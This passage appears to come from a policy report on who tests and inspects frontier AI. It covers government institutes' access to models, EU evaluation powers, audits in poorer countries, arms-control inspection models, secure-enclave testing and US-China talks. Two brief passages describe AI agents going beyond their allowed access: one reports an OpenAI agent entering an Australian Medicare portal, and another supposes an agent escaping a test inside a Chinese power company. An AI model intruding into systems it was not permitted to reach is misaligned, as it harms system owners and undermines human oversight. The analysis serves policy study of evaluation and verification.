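British testers could still examine Fable 5.1, which Anthropic built on the same underlying model and offers to the public. But Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards in hacking and biology, so a tester who asks it for help with a pathogen mostly learns how well the safeguards work. If B relied on a British pass for Fable 5.1, it would know little about what the model could do once someone got past the safeguards.

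Three weeks later the problem also affected OpenAI, when the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, reportedly asked it and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (2026), citing Politico, names the new models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The US government also wanted time to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

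The security argument has some force, because a model that can find flaws in government networks is dangerous to share. The official's account is also consistent with Britain's early look at Astra, if the Americans saw it first. But the tone had changed since 2024, when the American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and NIST said it would give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British partners.

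On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports, citing The Telegraph, that the White House changed course after he lobbied it. Narayan did not list all the models, and ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him saying of this access that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

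The institute's access depended on decisions by American companies and officials, and a minister's lobbying seems to have restored it. Its testers' skill is unlikely to have fallen in September and recovered in October, so B should treat a gap in the British record as missing information, not as a sign of declining skill. B should also watch whether British reports on American models become less critical, now that everyone knows how quickly the institute can lose access.

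Governments abroad also rely on American companies to tell them when a test goes wrong. An OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and Australia received notice late. Australia is a member of the Network, but membership doesn't oblige companies to report incidents to members. An institute that learns of an intrusion late has less chance to examine the affected system while the evidence is fresh.

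### Europe's access by law

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without an invitation from the company that provides it. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives it this power, and it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since 2 August 2026. It may evaluate a model when the company's documents aren't enough to establish whether the company is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

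On paper, the Commission's legal power to examine models puts it in a much stronger position than Britain, because a company can't respond to an embarrassing report by withholding its next model. Britain has a long record of evaluations but no legal right to examine new models. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power on any model yet, and until it publishes an evaluation, B can't judge how well it does them.

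The law also applies only to models that companies put on the EU market, so a company could probably keep a model like Mythos 5.1 outside it by offering the model only to Americans. The Commission's power to evaluate models is better suited to checking one that Europeans already use than to testing one before release, when a bad result could still stop the release. If the US government repeated the June directive while the Commission was evaluating an American company's model, the company would have to break American law or pay the European fine. The June case suggests it would obey the US government, since Anthropic cut off all its customers within a day of the letter.

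### Who checks AI in the Global South

Many governments outside the rich world use AI in public services that hardly anyone examines, which is a more basic problem than missing invitations. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard tried to measure this lack of scrutiny, using six pieces of work by Eticas, their auditing organisation, and a count of the audits that others had published.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published outside audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. On the strictest definition, there were 10 to 15. They found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, although they often can't tell which are still in use.

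In one of their own cases, an audit examined a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk. The model's headline accuracy measure was 0.94 out of 1, which describes how well it ranks children overall. But at the threshold that triggers an alert, it flagged 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

The system would also raise many false alarms. About 3 children in 1,000 experience such a separation, and the system suggests alerts for the top 5% of scores. Out of 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000, including about 219 of the 300 whom the authorities go on to separate, so roughly 4% of alerts would be for such a child. Some of the other children flagged may still need help, since the authorities miss many children in danger. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned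 it never published it.

Lack of access can stop an audit even earlier. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, could not get access to it, and published its methods and human rights findings instead. If a large international organisation can't get access, a new national institute may not do much better unless a law or a funder secures it.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the gap is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem", because auditors appear where somebody pays for audits. Their evidence only partly supports this. Each of their engagements took place because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme paid for it, but Eticas, which did the work, had already completed several hundred audits and assessments elsewhere. The cases show that an experienced foreign team can audit systems in Brazil or Kenya when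 someone funds it, but they are much weaker evidence that a local team could. The claim that such audits are cheap would also be more convincing if it included prices.

The paper describes no search procedure, so nobody can repeat its count. Two of its three full audits remain unpublished, so readers can't check their findings. Eticas also sells audits, and the paper's main recommendation is that funders should require them. The low count is still plausible. Even if it missed half of the published audits, the true total would be under 40, for regions that hold most of the world's people.

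They also argue that auditors need data on what happened to people more than they need access to a model's inner workings. The argument is good when applied to a system that scores families, where a poorly funded institute could do valuable work without access to any company's most secret model. It doesn't apply to A's pathogen test, because B wants the answer before anyone has grown anything, when there would be no such data.

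### Does success breed access?

Money, access and reputation may reinforce one another. Money pays for staff and computers, companies give access to the institutes that can use their models well, and access produces a record that builds reputation, which brings more money and access. Britain mostly fits this pattern, but events in September showed that Washington can block access however good an institute's record is. The United States fits less well. If CAISI's budget is still near $10 million, it has better access than Britain with a fraction of the money, most likely because the companies are American.

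Singapore is a more hopeful case. It has no frontier developer of its own and no obvious leverage over American companies, yet it ran the main tests in the Network's language exercise and in the fraud and data-leak part of the agent exercise. It gained this role by working on something the larger institutes had neglected. *Safer together*, an article written before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, reports that Singapore's media authority and its AI Verify Foundation were working with Anthropic to attack models across languages and cultures. The joint exercises came later, so Singapore had some access before it had built most of its testing record. The exercises used models that the institutes could run without early access.

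This makes the loop easier to enter than it first appears, though money helps. Singapore had S$50 million for its research centre before the centre became an institute. Its record of testing for harmful answers in ten languages is also weak evidence of how well it would carry out other tests.

Kenya has a seat in the Network, but no documented record of running a model in the joint exercises. A lack of money would be the usual explanation, along with a lack of access, which is only partly true of Kenya. Four of the 13 light assessments that Eticas carried out with GIZ, Germany's development agency, involved Kenyan projects: a climate advice chatbot, a guide to government services, a farming assistant shared with India, and a collection of texts in Kenyan languages. Across the 13 projects, developers willingly shared documents, code, training data and models. Germany paid for the assessments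 and Eticas, a foreign organisation, carried them out, so Eticas gained most of the track record. With the same funding, a Kenyan institute could have built up some of that record, though not a record on frontier models.

The missing record also leaves more room for prejudice. Suppose B assumes a false-pass rate of 10% for Britain and 50% for Kenya, as firmly as if it had seen each institute test ten dangerous models, with Britain missing one and Kenya five. If each institute then tests 12 dangerous models and misses none, B's estimates fall to 1 in 22 (5%) for Britain and 5 in 22 (23%) for Kenya. Kenya's rate is now just below the 24% that B can accept for its hospitals. If Kenya never gets the 12 models, its estimated rate stays at 50%, even if its testers would have caught every one.

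## Who should inspect when the parties are rivals

So far B has been a buyer deciding whether to believe a report. Suppose instead that A and B are rivals that have promised each other not to train models above some level of danger. B now needs to know about models that A hasn't put on sale and may not have disclosed. B is unlikely to stake its security on people A employs, however good the record of A's institute. The negotiators therefore have to decide who else may enter A's data centres, who pays these inspectors, and who receives their findings.

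### Three ways to inspect

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, sort past arms control inspections into three models.

In party-on-party inspection, the states inspect each other with their own staff. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked this way. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked that no truck left with a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither government had to believe the other's officials, because each had its own inspectors on site.

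The second model is an inspectorate that the parties create by treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague. Its inspectors, about 100 in number, work for the organisation and not for their home governments.

In delegated inspection, the parties assign the work to an existing body. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Delegation saves the years it takes to build an inspectorate, but it requires a body that both rivals already accept. AI has no obvious candidate, since China is outside the Network, the United States is outside WAICO, and neither group inspects anyone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving the IAEA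 AI duties and prefer a new body modelled on the OPCW.

The models differ most in who will believe the inspectors' findings. B will believe its own inspectors, but a third state, C, may not. Suppose C thinks there is a 10% chance that A is cheating, and that competent inspectors would catch cheating 90% of the time. B gains from embarrassing A, so C assumes that B's inspectors would accuse an innocent A 40% of the time. If they accuse A, C's estimate of the chance that A is cheating rises only to 20%. If C assumes that an international inspectorate would accuse an innocent A 5% of the time, an accusation from the inspectorate raises C's estimate to 67%.

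The missile treaty ended in roughly this way. Its inspections stopped in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, the evidence came from American intelligence services. Russia denied the charge, and everyone else had to decide whom to believe. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

Great powers can also influence an international inspectorate. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, and the member states voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstaining. An administrative tribunal later found his dismissal unlawful.

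Negotiators can also combine these models. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991. Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones, but they all report to the joint agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects both countries, which gives other states a second check. It helped that the two countries were already reconciling.

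### What 99 past mechanisms show

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements, covering 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance between 1959 and 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (in *Who Watches?*) and Andersson Sundén and colleagues have each used it to study which states chose which kind of inspector. In the table, "institutional" covers both treaty inspectorates and delegated bodies.

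| Mechanisms | Party-on-party | Institutional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In bilateral agreements | 58 (95%) | 3 (5%) | 61 |
| In multilateral agreements | 20 (53%) | 18 (47%) | 38 |
| All | 78 | 21 | 99 |
| Challenge inspections | 4 | 9 | 13 |

When two states make a deal, they almost always inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest this is because two parties can manage mutual inspection, while a large group can't easily coordinate it. For example, the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention form 18,528 pairs. The researchers add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

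Even in multilateral agreements, party-on-party inspection is slightly more common than an inspectorate. Negotiators chose an inspectorate about half the time, so the figures don't support a rule that many parties need one.

The last row of the table, on challenge inspections, is the most relevant to rivals because a state can demand one when it suspects another of cheating. Institutions run 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms, but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. About 43% of institutional mechanisms are for challenges, compared with about 5% of party-on-party ones. Chennery and colleagues conclude that the credibility of institutions matters in adversarial situations.

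That explanation is plausible, but another is that treaties in which the parties inspect each other often allow surprise visits without any accusation, which makes a separate challenge procedure less useful. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 short-notice inspections each per year.

The analysis has other limits. Both pieces came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 people worked with the data. One counts 31 agreements behind the 99 mechanisms and the other counts 33, and neither explains the difference. On either count, an average agreement contributes about three mechanisms, so a few long treaties can weigh heavily. Many of the bilateral agreements are also between Washington and Moscow. The "58 of 61" figure therefore describes that relationship more than rivals in general, and it is a poor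 guide to what Beijing would accept.

The figures also cover only the provisions written into agreements, not how often states used them or whether they caught violations. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection, although the treaty gives every party the right to one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They want an AI treaty to trigger inspections automatically when monitors detect unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help a small state that suspects a large one, but someone would still have to set the threshold for unusual activity, and the great powers would surely insist on a say.

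The database also suggests a division of labour. Institutional inspectors tend to get access to whole areas, while states inspecting each other look more closely at particular items. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. All ten clauses in which states promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar equipment are in bilateral agreements. In an AI agreement, satellites could help each rival count the other's large data centres and estimate their power use, but they couldn't show whether a data centre was training a weather model or a model that can hack.

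Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral "government-to-lab oversight" and building towards an international inspectorate. The history supports the inspectorate reasonably well, but not the starting point, because a government that supervises an AI company is not inspecting a rival state. The database has no evidence on how well such supervision works.

### The inspectors in Iraq

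An inspectorate can be skilled, formally independent and right about the weapons, and still lose the inspected state's cooperation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up UNSCOM, a commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It did much of this well, supervising the destruction of large chemical stocks and, in 1995, getting Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme it had denied for four years.

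UNSCOM had few staff of its own. Governments lent it experts and usually kept paying them, and several governments, especially the United States, gave it intelligence. It could hardly have managed without this help, because Iraq was hiding things and the UN has no spies. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were working for foreign intelligence services.

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the complaint was partly true. American intelligence had used the inspections as cover to listen to Iraqi military communications, and had put eavesdropping equipment into UNSCOM's monitoring system, reportedly without telling the commission. Officials in Washington confirmed parts of the story to reporters. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors back in for almost four years.

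UNSCOM did respectably on competence, candour and access, and the scandal didn't show that its reports were false. Iraq's grievance was over what the inspectors' home governments learned during the inspections. An inspected state needs inspectors who are discreet as well as honest, particularly if leaked information goes to people who are choosing bombing targets.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN staff. The UN Charter forbids such staff to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC recruited inspectors from as many countries as it could. The UN paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue that it held, so governments no longer had their own employees on the teams. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, still accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the commission give them none in return.

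This met Iraq's main objection, but Iraq let UNMOVIC in only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening war, so the reforms don't fully explain its decision. In under four months UNMOVIC made more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles, though Blix reported open questions and asked for some more months. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway, and an American-led search afterwards found no stockpiles either. Better employment rules had made the inspectors more acceptable to Iraq, but they gave the United States and Britain no reason to wait for the inspectors' findings.

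UNMOVIC's model would be expensive for an AI inspectorate to copy. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors at the bottom of the engineers' range would cost $50 million a year in salaries alone. If the parties refused to pay that much, the inspectorate would be tempted to borrow experts still paid by their governments or companies, a practice that got UNSCOM into trouble. The OPCW also makes most of its staff leave after seven years. Such a limit keeps anyone from holding a post indefinitely, but an AI inspector near the end of a term would be looking for work at the companies under inspection.

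### Checks that need less trust

Discretion matters even more in AI than it did in Iraq. An inspector who leaves with a copy of a model's weights has the model, while memorising the layout of a missile factory isn't enough to build the missile. A state can't show a rival its AI's most dangerous abilities in detail without teaching the rival how to get them. Technical means can help by letting inspectors learn the answer to one agreed question and very little else.

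From 2007, British and Norwegian experts jointly designed an "information barrier" for inspecting nuclear warheads. The device measures the radiation from a sealed container but shows only a green or a red light, because Britain may not give warhead secrets to a non-nuclear state and Norway may not receive them. Since both teams had designed the device and could examine it, the Norwegians had reason to trust its result and the British had reason to let them see it.

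The AI equivalent starts with jointly inspected code. Experts from A and B read every line of the program that will run the test and agree on what it may report. Each side then builds the program on its own machines, and they check that the hashes of the two copies match. This lets B check that the program uses the agreed questions, and A check that it reports a score and doesn't copy the weights. Both still rely on their own experts to understand the code, and on whoever chose the questions. If the questions don't cover the dangerous ability, the program will miss it every time, even though both sides approved the program.

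The program then has to run on somebody's computer, but secure computing makes it matter less whose. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps data encrypted from the machine's owner while it is being used. The chip can also sign a statement of which code it is running. A and B each check this statement against the hash of the agreed program, then A loads its model and B loads its secret test questions. The enclave releases only the result, so B never sees the weights, and A's engineers never see the questions and can't train the model to pass them.

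OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has demonstrated the method with the UK institute as the evaluator and Anthropic as the developer. A small public model and non-sensitive questions stood in for the secrets each side would normally protect. The trial showed that the procedure works from end to end. It could not show that rivals would accept the procedure, because the UK institute and Anthropic were on good terms and could have resolved any problem informally.

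Rivals may not trust the chip itself. Nvidia, an American company, makes the leading AI chips, and a signature from an Nvidia chip means most to someone who trusts Nvidia and the US government. China would want to examine the chips first, and the United States would want the same for a Huawei chip. B also can't learn from the enclave whether A loaded the right model. If A's hospitals or army use a different version, the score is correct for the tested model but doesn't apply to the one in use. B could compare the hash of each deployed model with the hash of the tested one, but it would need some right to send people to collect those hashes.

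A data centre that both sides have checked would solve part of this problem. A and B would choose the hardware together, take random samples of the chips apart, watch the installation, and guard the building jointly from then on. They could use it to run tests and to check what A's other data centres have been doing. A would keep records of its computing jobs, B would pick some at random, and the joint centre would rerun them to see whether the results match the records.

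Checking a sample takes much less computing than repeating all the work. Suppose A declares 10,000 pieces of work and misdescribes 100 of them. If B picks 300 at random, it has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 100 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so the joint centre would have to rerun only 3% of the declared work. Sampling doesn't cover data centres that A hasn't declared. For those, B still depends on satellites, intelligence and people inside A who are willing to talk.

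None of these methods has yet settled a dispute between rival governments. They also work best on questions with numerical answers. If an agreement forbids models that give "serious help" with a pathogen, for example, the two sides will have to agree on which biologists should read what a model wrote and decide whether it would help.

### Would a neutral state do better?

B might accept biologists from a country with no stake in the contest. Switzerland and Singapore are the usual suggestions. Neither has a company that competes with the leading American and Chinese developers, so their testers have little reason to skew a result to favor a domestic company. Switzerland has hosted talks between enemies for generations and has a respected weapons laboratory at Spiez. Singapore has decent relations with both Washington and Beijing, and its AI institute has a record in the Network's joint tests.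 Such a neutral laboratory could plausibly persuade C when B's own inspectors could not.

Neutral states have a less reassuring record than their reputation suggests. For decades a Swiss company, Crypto AG, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which chose it partly because it was Swiss. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it weaken the machines so that the two agencies could read the messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993. A Chinese negotiator offered a Swiss-run enclave will certainly know about this case.

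A state's neutrality also depends on whether other states recognise it. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Russia then said it no longer considered Switzerland neutral. Singapore imposed its own sanctions. Both had good reasons, but a state that wants its neighbours to object to invasions can't promise that every future party will consider it neutral.

A party to a dispute can use a neutral laboratory's reputation to support its own claims, as happened to Switzerland's Spiez laboratory in 2018. The OPCW had sent several laboratories samples from Salisbury, England, where someone had poisoned a former Russian spy. Russia's foreign minister announced that Spiez had found a different, Western-made chemical. The OPCW explained that this chemical came from a control sample it had added to check the laboratories' work. Spiez had measured correctly and had no part in the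 misreading, but the claim sounded more credible because the laboratory was Swiss.

For AI, the larger weakness is that a neutral inspectorate would need advanced chips and access to models, and the great powers control both. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, including Switzerland and Singapore. The Trump administration withdrew it in May before it took effect, but the government could issue another. The American order of June 2026, which cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models, would have applied to Swiss and Singaporean testers too. Singapore also relies on the American navy for part of its security, and China is its largest trading partner. It could probably survive publishing one result that angered either country, but a long series of such results would be much harder to survive.

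The 1953 Korean armistice set up a commission of four neutral states to check that neither side brought in new weapons. The UN side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were neutral mainly in that they hadn't fought in the war. The inspectors disagreed according to which side had nominated them. In 1956 the American-led command stopped the inspections in the South, accusing the North of breaking the limits and the communist members of spying. The commission continued to exist but no longer had its main task.

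Letting each rival pick its own neutrals gives each side a sympathetic panel member and makes deadlock likely. It may be better to have neutral staff work alongside inspectors from both rivals. The rivals' inspectors would watch the test and object immediately to any fault, and the neutral staff would write the report for other states. A neutral state could host the joint data centre with the same mix of staff. If the United States or China then cut off the chips or the models, the other rival and the rest of the world would at least see who had done it. This arrangement doesn't require anyone to trust a neutral state such as Switzerland completely, because corruption would go unnoticed only if both the American and Chinese inspectors missed it.

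### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are the rivals for whom this matters most, and they have not agreed to any inspections. They have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and the results became broader and vaguer over time.

| Summit | What came out on AI | Form |
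|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A planned protocol on keeping the most powerful models from non-state actors | Interview with the US Treasury Secretary |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Written statements from both governments |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans to take part in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Spoken remarks by American officials |

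In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol for best practices against non-state bad actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Rivals can agree on this fairly easily, because neither loses by keeping terrorists away from its models. Bessent said in the same interview that keeping the American lead over China was "of utmost importance".

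The incident channel is the most definite result so far. The United States proposed it in the talks of 20–21 September, for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The two governments adopted it at the summit a few days later, along with the dialogue, and both put this in writing. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* relays a Chinese foreign ministry statement that matches the American one on the main points. The governments didn't settle what to call the subject. The White House wrote that both sides would use "super intelligence", while the ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

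Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, the American public broadcaster, that an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country is one likely trigger. He thinks each government would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold and find technical staff to run the channel. The domestic rules matter because if an American company doesn't tell Washington that its agent got into a Chinese network, Washington has nothing to pass on, and Beijing may take its silence as a sign of guilt.

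If Washington notifies Beijing that an agent inside a Chinese power company escaped from a test, Beijing still has to decide whether to believe that it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The agent's logs would be good evidence, and so would a copy of the agent that Chinese experts could run in a sealed environment, but neither government has announced that it would share such things. A notice sent before the victim detected anything would be somewhat persuasive on its own, because an attacker would rarely send one.

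The US and China have published no agreement on testing, but before the Shenzhen summit Bessent said he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods has some value because two institutes that use the same test can compare results on models that both can download, and could later turn the test into jointly inspected code. But neither side would learn anything about a particular secret model from hearing how the other tests models in general. Trump had already set a limit in September, when he said of sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

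The Shenzhen results are harder to pin down. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this. Such an agreement would also be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell from outside whether the officer who pressed the button had thought about the decision. Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has explained what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

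Finance and trade officials run the dialogue. In September, Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the exchange within consultations on economic and trade issues. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry in October when the next meeting would be and at what level, a spokeswoman referred the question to the "competent department" without naming it, Beijing Daily reported. Taiwan's United Daily News later gave the date as 27 November and reported that preparations were again being made through the trade talks.

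Senior economic officials have influence with their presidents that a laboratory director seldom has. But they are also used to trading concessions across issues, so a dispute about tariffs or chips could delay an unrelated warning system. The Treasury already works on tariffs and chips. Two days before the Shenzhen summit opened, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

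Public accounts of the dialogue don't mention a testing institute on either side. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions could house the technical staff, but neither country has one that is clearly suited to the role. The American institute has a duty to represent American interests, and foreigners can't tell whether China's association is authorized to speak for its government. Each side would probably have to name a small technical office with a narrower job and publish what that office is authorized to promise.

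In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, nobody will need to choose between the three models of inspection soon. But the incident channel raises a small version of the same choice. Somebody will have to examine the logs after the first serious notice, and the two governments have not said whether the sender's experts, the receiver's, or anyone else's would do it.

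## Who writes the technical standards, and how votes and resources shape them

SC 42, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, is writing a standard on what an AI agent's logs should contain, which experts need to know when they examine the logs after an incident. It is also writing standards on testing AI systems and managing their risks. The United States and China both vote in SC 42, so B could cite the committee's standards to either country.

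The standards are voluntary, but governments can write them into laws and contracts. World Trade Organization rules also generally require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country may therefore have to apply a standard it did not help draft.

### From proposal to publication

| Stage | Who acts | What it takes to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, a committee secretariat or certain outside organisations | Two-thirds of the voting members that vote, and at least five that commit experts |
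| Working draft | A project editor and experts | Consensus, as judged by the working group's convenor |
| Committee draft | National bodies, which send comments | Consensus, or two-thirds if there is doubt |
| Enquiry | All national bodies in ISO and IEC | Two-thirds of the committee's voting members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final vote, if the text has changed technically | The same | The same |

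Abstentions don't count in any of these votes. SC 42 also publishes technical specifications, which need approval from two-thirds of its voting members. Its technical reports need a simple majority and contain no requirements.

One current project would create a common framework for describing machine-learning models, which B could use to check that the model its hospitals are buying is the one A's institute tested. The proposal came through SC 42's working group on data, with an outline and a Chinese candidate for editor, Wanzhong Ma. At a meeting in Versailles in October 2024, SC 42 agreed to put the proposal to a twelve-week ballot. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record that Britain and the United States objected and seven other countries abstained.

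The proposal passed anyway. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), on the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42, lists the framework among the international projects that Chinese experts were leading in December 2025.

The editor then writes the text with experts nominated by national bodies. These experts speak for themselves and work without a formal vote. They can still change what the standard is about at this stage, whereas by the enquiry most countries are choosing between yes, no and a list of corrections. The process often takes three years. For a standard on AI systems that nudge people's behaviour, SC 42 planned the enquiry for June 2026 and publication for April 2027.

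Outside organisations can take part in SC 42 without a vote. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) reports that the committee has adopted a project proposed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. ISO lists 28 of these non-voting organisations, including UNESCO and Consumers International. Ten are European, including the European Commission and the European Parliament, but none represents Africa, Latin America or Asia as a region.

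### A ballot with 49 members

In a presentation, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 describes its system as "one country one vote". In September 2025 the committee had 49 voting members and 26 observers. Observers can't vote on most committee business, but they can vote at the enquiry stage, as can ISO and IEC members that don't belong to SC 42.

| Votes of the 49 members | Votes of other countries | Members in favour | All votes against | Result |
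|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 yes, 12 no | None | 76% | 24% | Passes |
| 36 yes, 13 no | None | 73% | 27% | Fails |
| 33 yes, 16 no | 20 yes | 67% | 23% | Passes |
| 32 yes, 17 no | 20 yes | 65% | 25% | Fails |

If only the 49 members vote, 13 can block a standard. If 20 other countries also vote, all in favor, blocking it takes 17 members. A country that has never sent an expert can therefore help outvote countries that have worked on the text for years.

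Neither the United States nor China can block anything alone. A list from around 2024 includes 16 EU countries among 41 voting members. If all 16 are still members, they could block a standard together when nobody outside the committee votes. But they often disagree. When SC 42 considered a proposal at Versailles on the quality of AI-generated data, Germany objected, Austria and Luxembourg abstained, and no other EU country objected or abstained.

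Companies and governments can also recruit voters. In 2007 Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, came to a vote in SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1. About ten countries became voting members in the months before, and most of them voted yes. The format still failed, with 53% of the voting members in favour, but after revisions it passed in 2008 with 75%. Some of the new members then didn't vote in other ballots, which made it hard for the subcommittee on document formats to get enough votes for its ordinary work.

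WAICO, which coordinates standards, could try something similar in AI. At least five of its 37 named signatories (Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Russia) seem to have been voting members of SC 42 by late 2024. If the other 32 joined the 49 current voting members, the signatories would have 37 of 81 votes. Voting together, they could block any standard, but they would be well short of the two-thirds needed to pass one. So far there is no sign that they plan to do this.

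### Where equal votes stop

Wael Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since JTC 1 created it in 2017, and ISO lists his term as running until the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariats of SC 42 and JTC 1. The other posts are more widely spread. The table counts the 19 officer posts in SC 42's 2025 plan, including representatives of partner committees, and the 27 project editorships that SC 42 renewed at Versailles.

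| Country | Officer posts, September 2025 | Editorships renewed, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 2 |
| Ireland | 4 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 0 | 4 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 |
| Canada, India | 0 each | 2 each |
| Australia, France | 1 each | 1 each |
| Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each | 0 each |
| Austria, Sweden | 0 each | 1 each |

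Ireland, with about 5 million people and no frontier AI developer of its own, has four officer posts, as many as the United States. Three people fill the four posts. A few experts can evidently give a small country a large role if they have time to do the work and their employers let them.

Holding the chair and secretariat doesn't guarantee that the United States gets its way, either. The US objected to four resolutions at Versailles and Britain objected to six, and all of them passed. A secretariat probably influences schedules and procedure more than results, though schedules may determine whether a country that is short of staff can take part.

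SC 42 has five working groups and six active joint groups with other committees, so a national body with one expert can follow only a small part of the work. About 250 people attend the main meetings, an average of between three and four per national body, and half of them attend online. SC 42 has more than 800 experts. According to SESEC, China has over 100 of them, so it has about an eighth of the experts but only one of the 49 votes.

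Some registered experts are inactive. The *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, published by BIS, India's national standards body, names people who said they would contribute to particular standards. BIS has noted "No further response" beside three of the first four names. China's figure of 100 may also include inactive experts.

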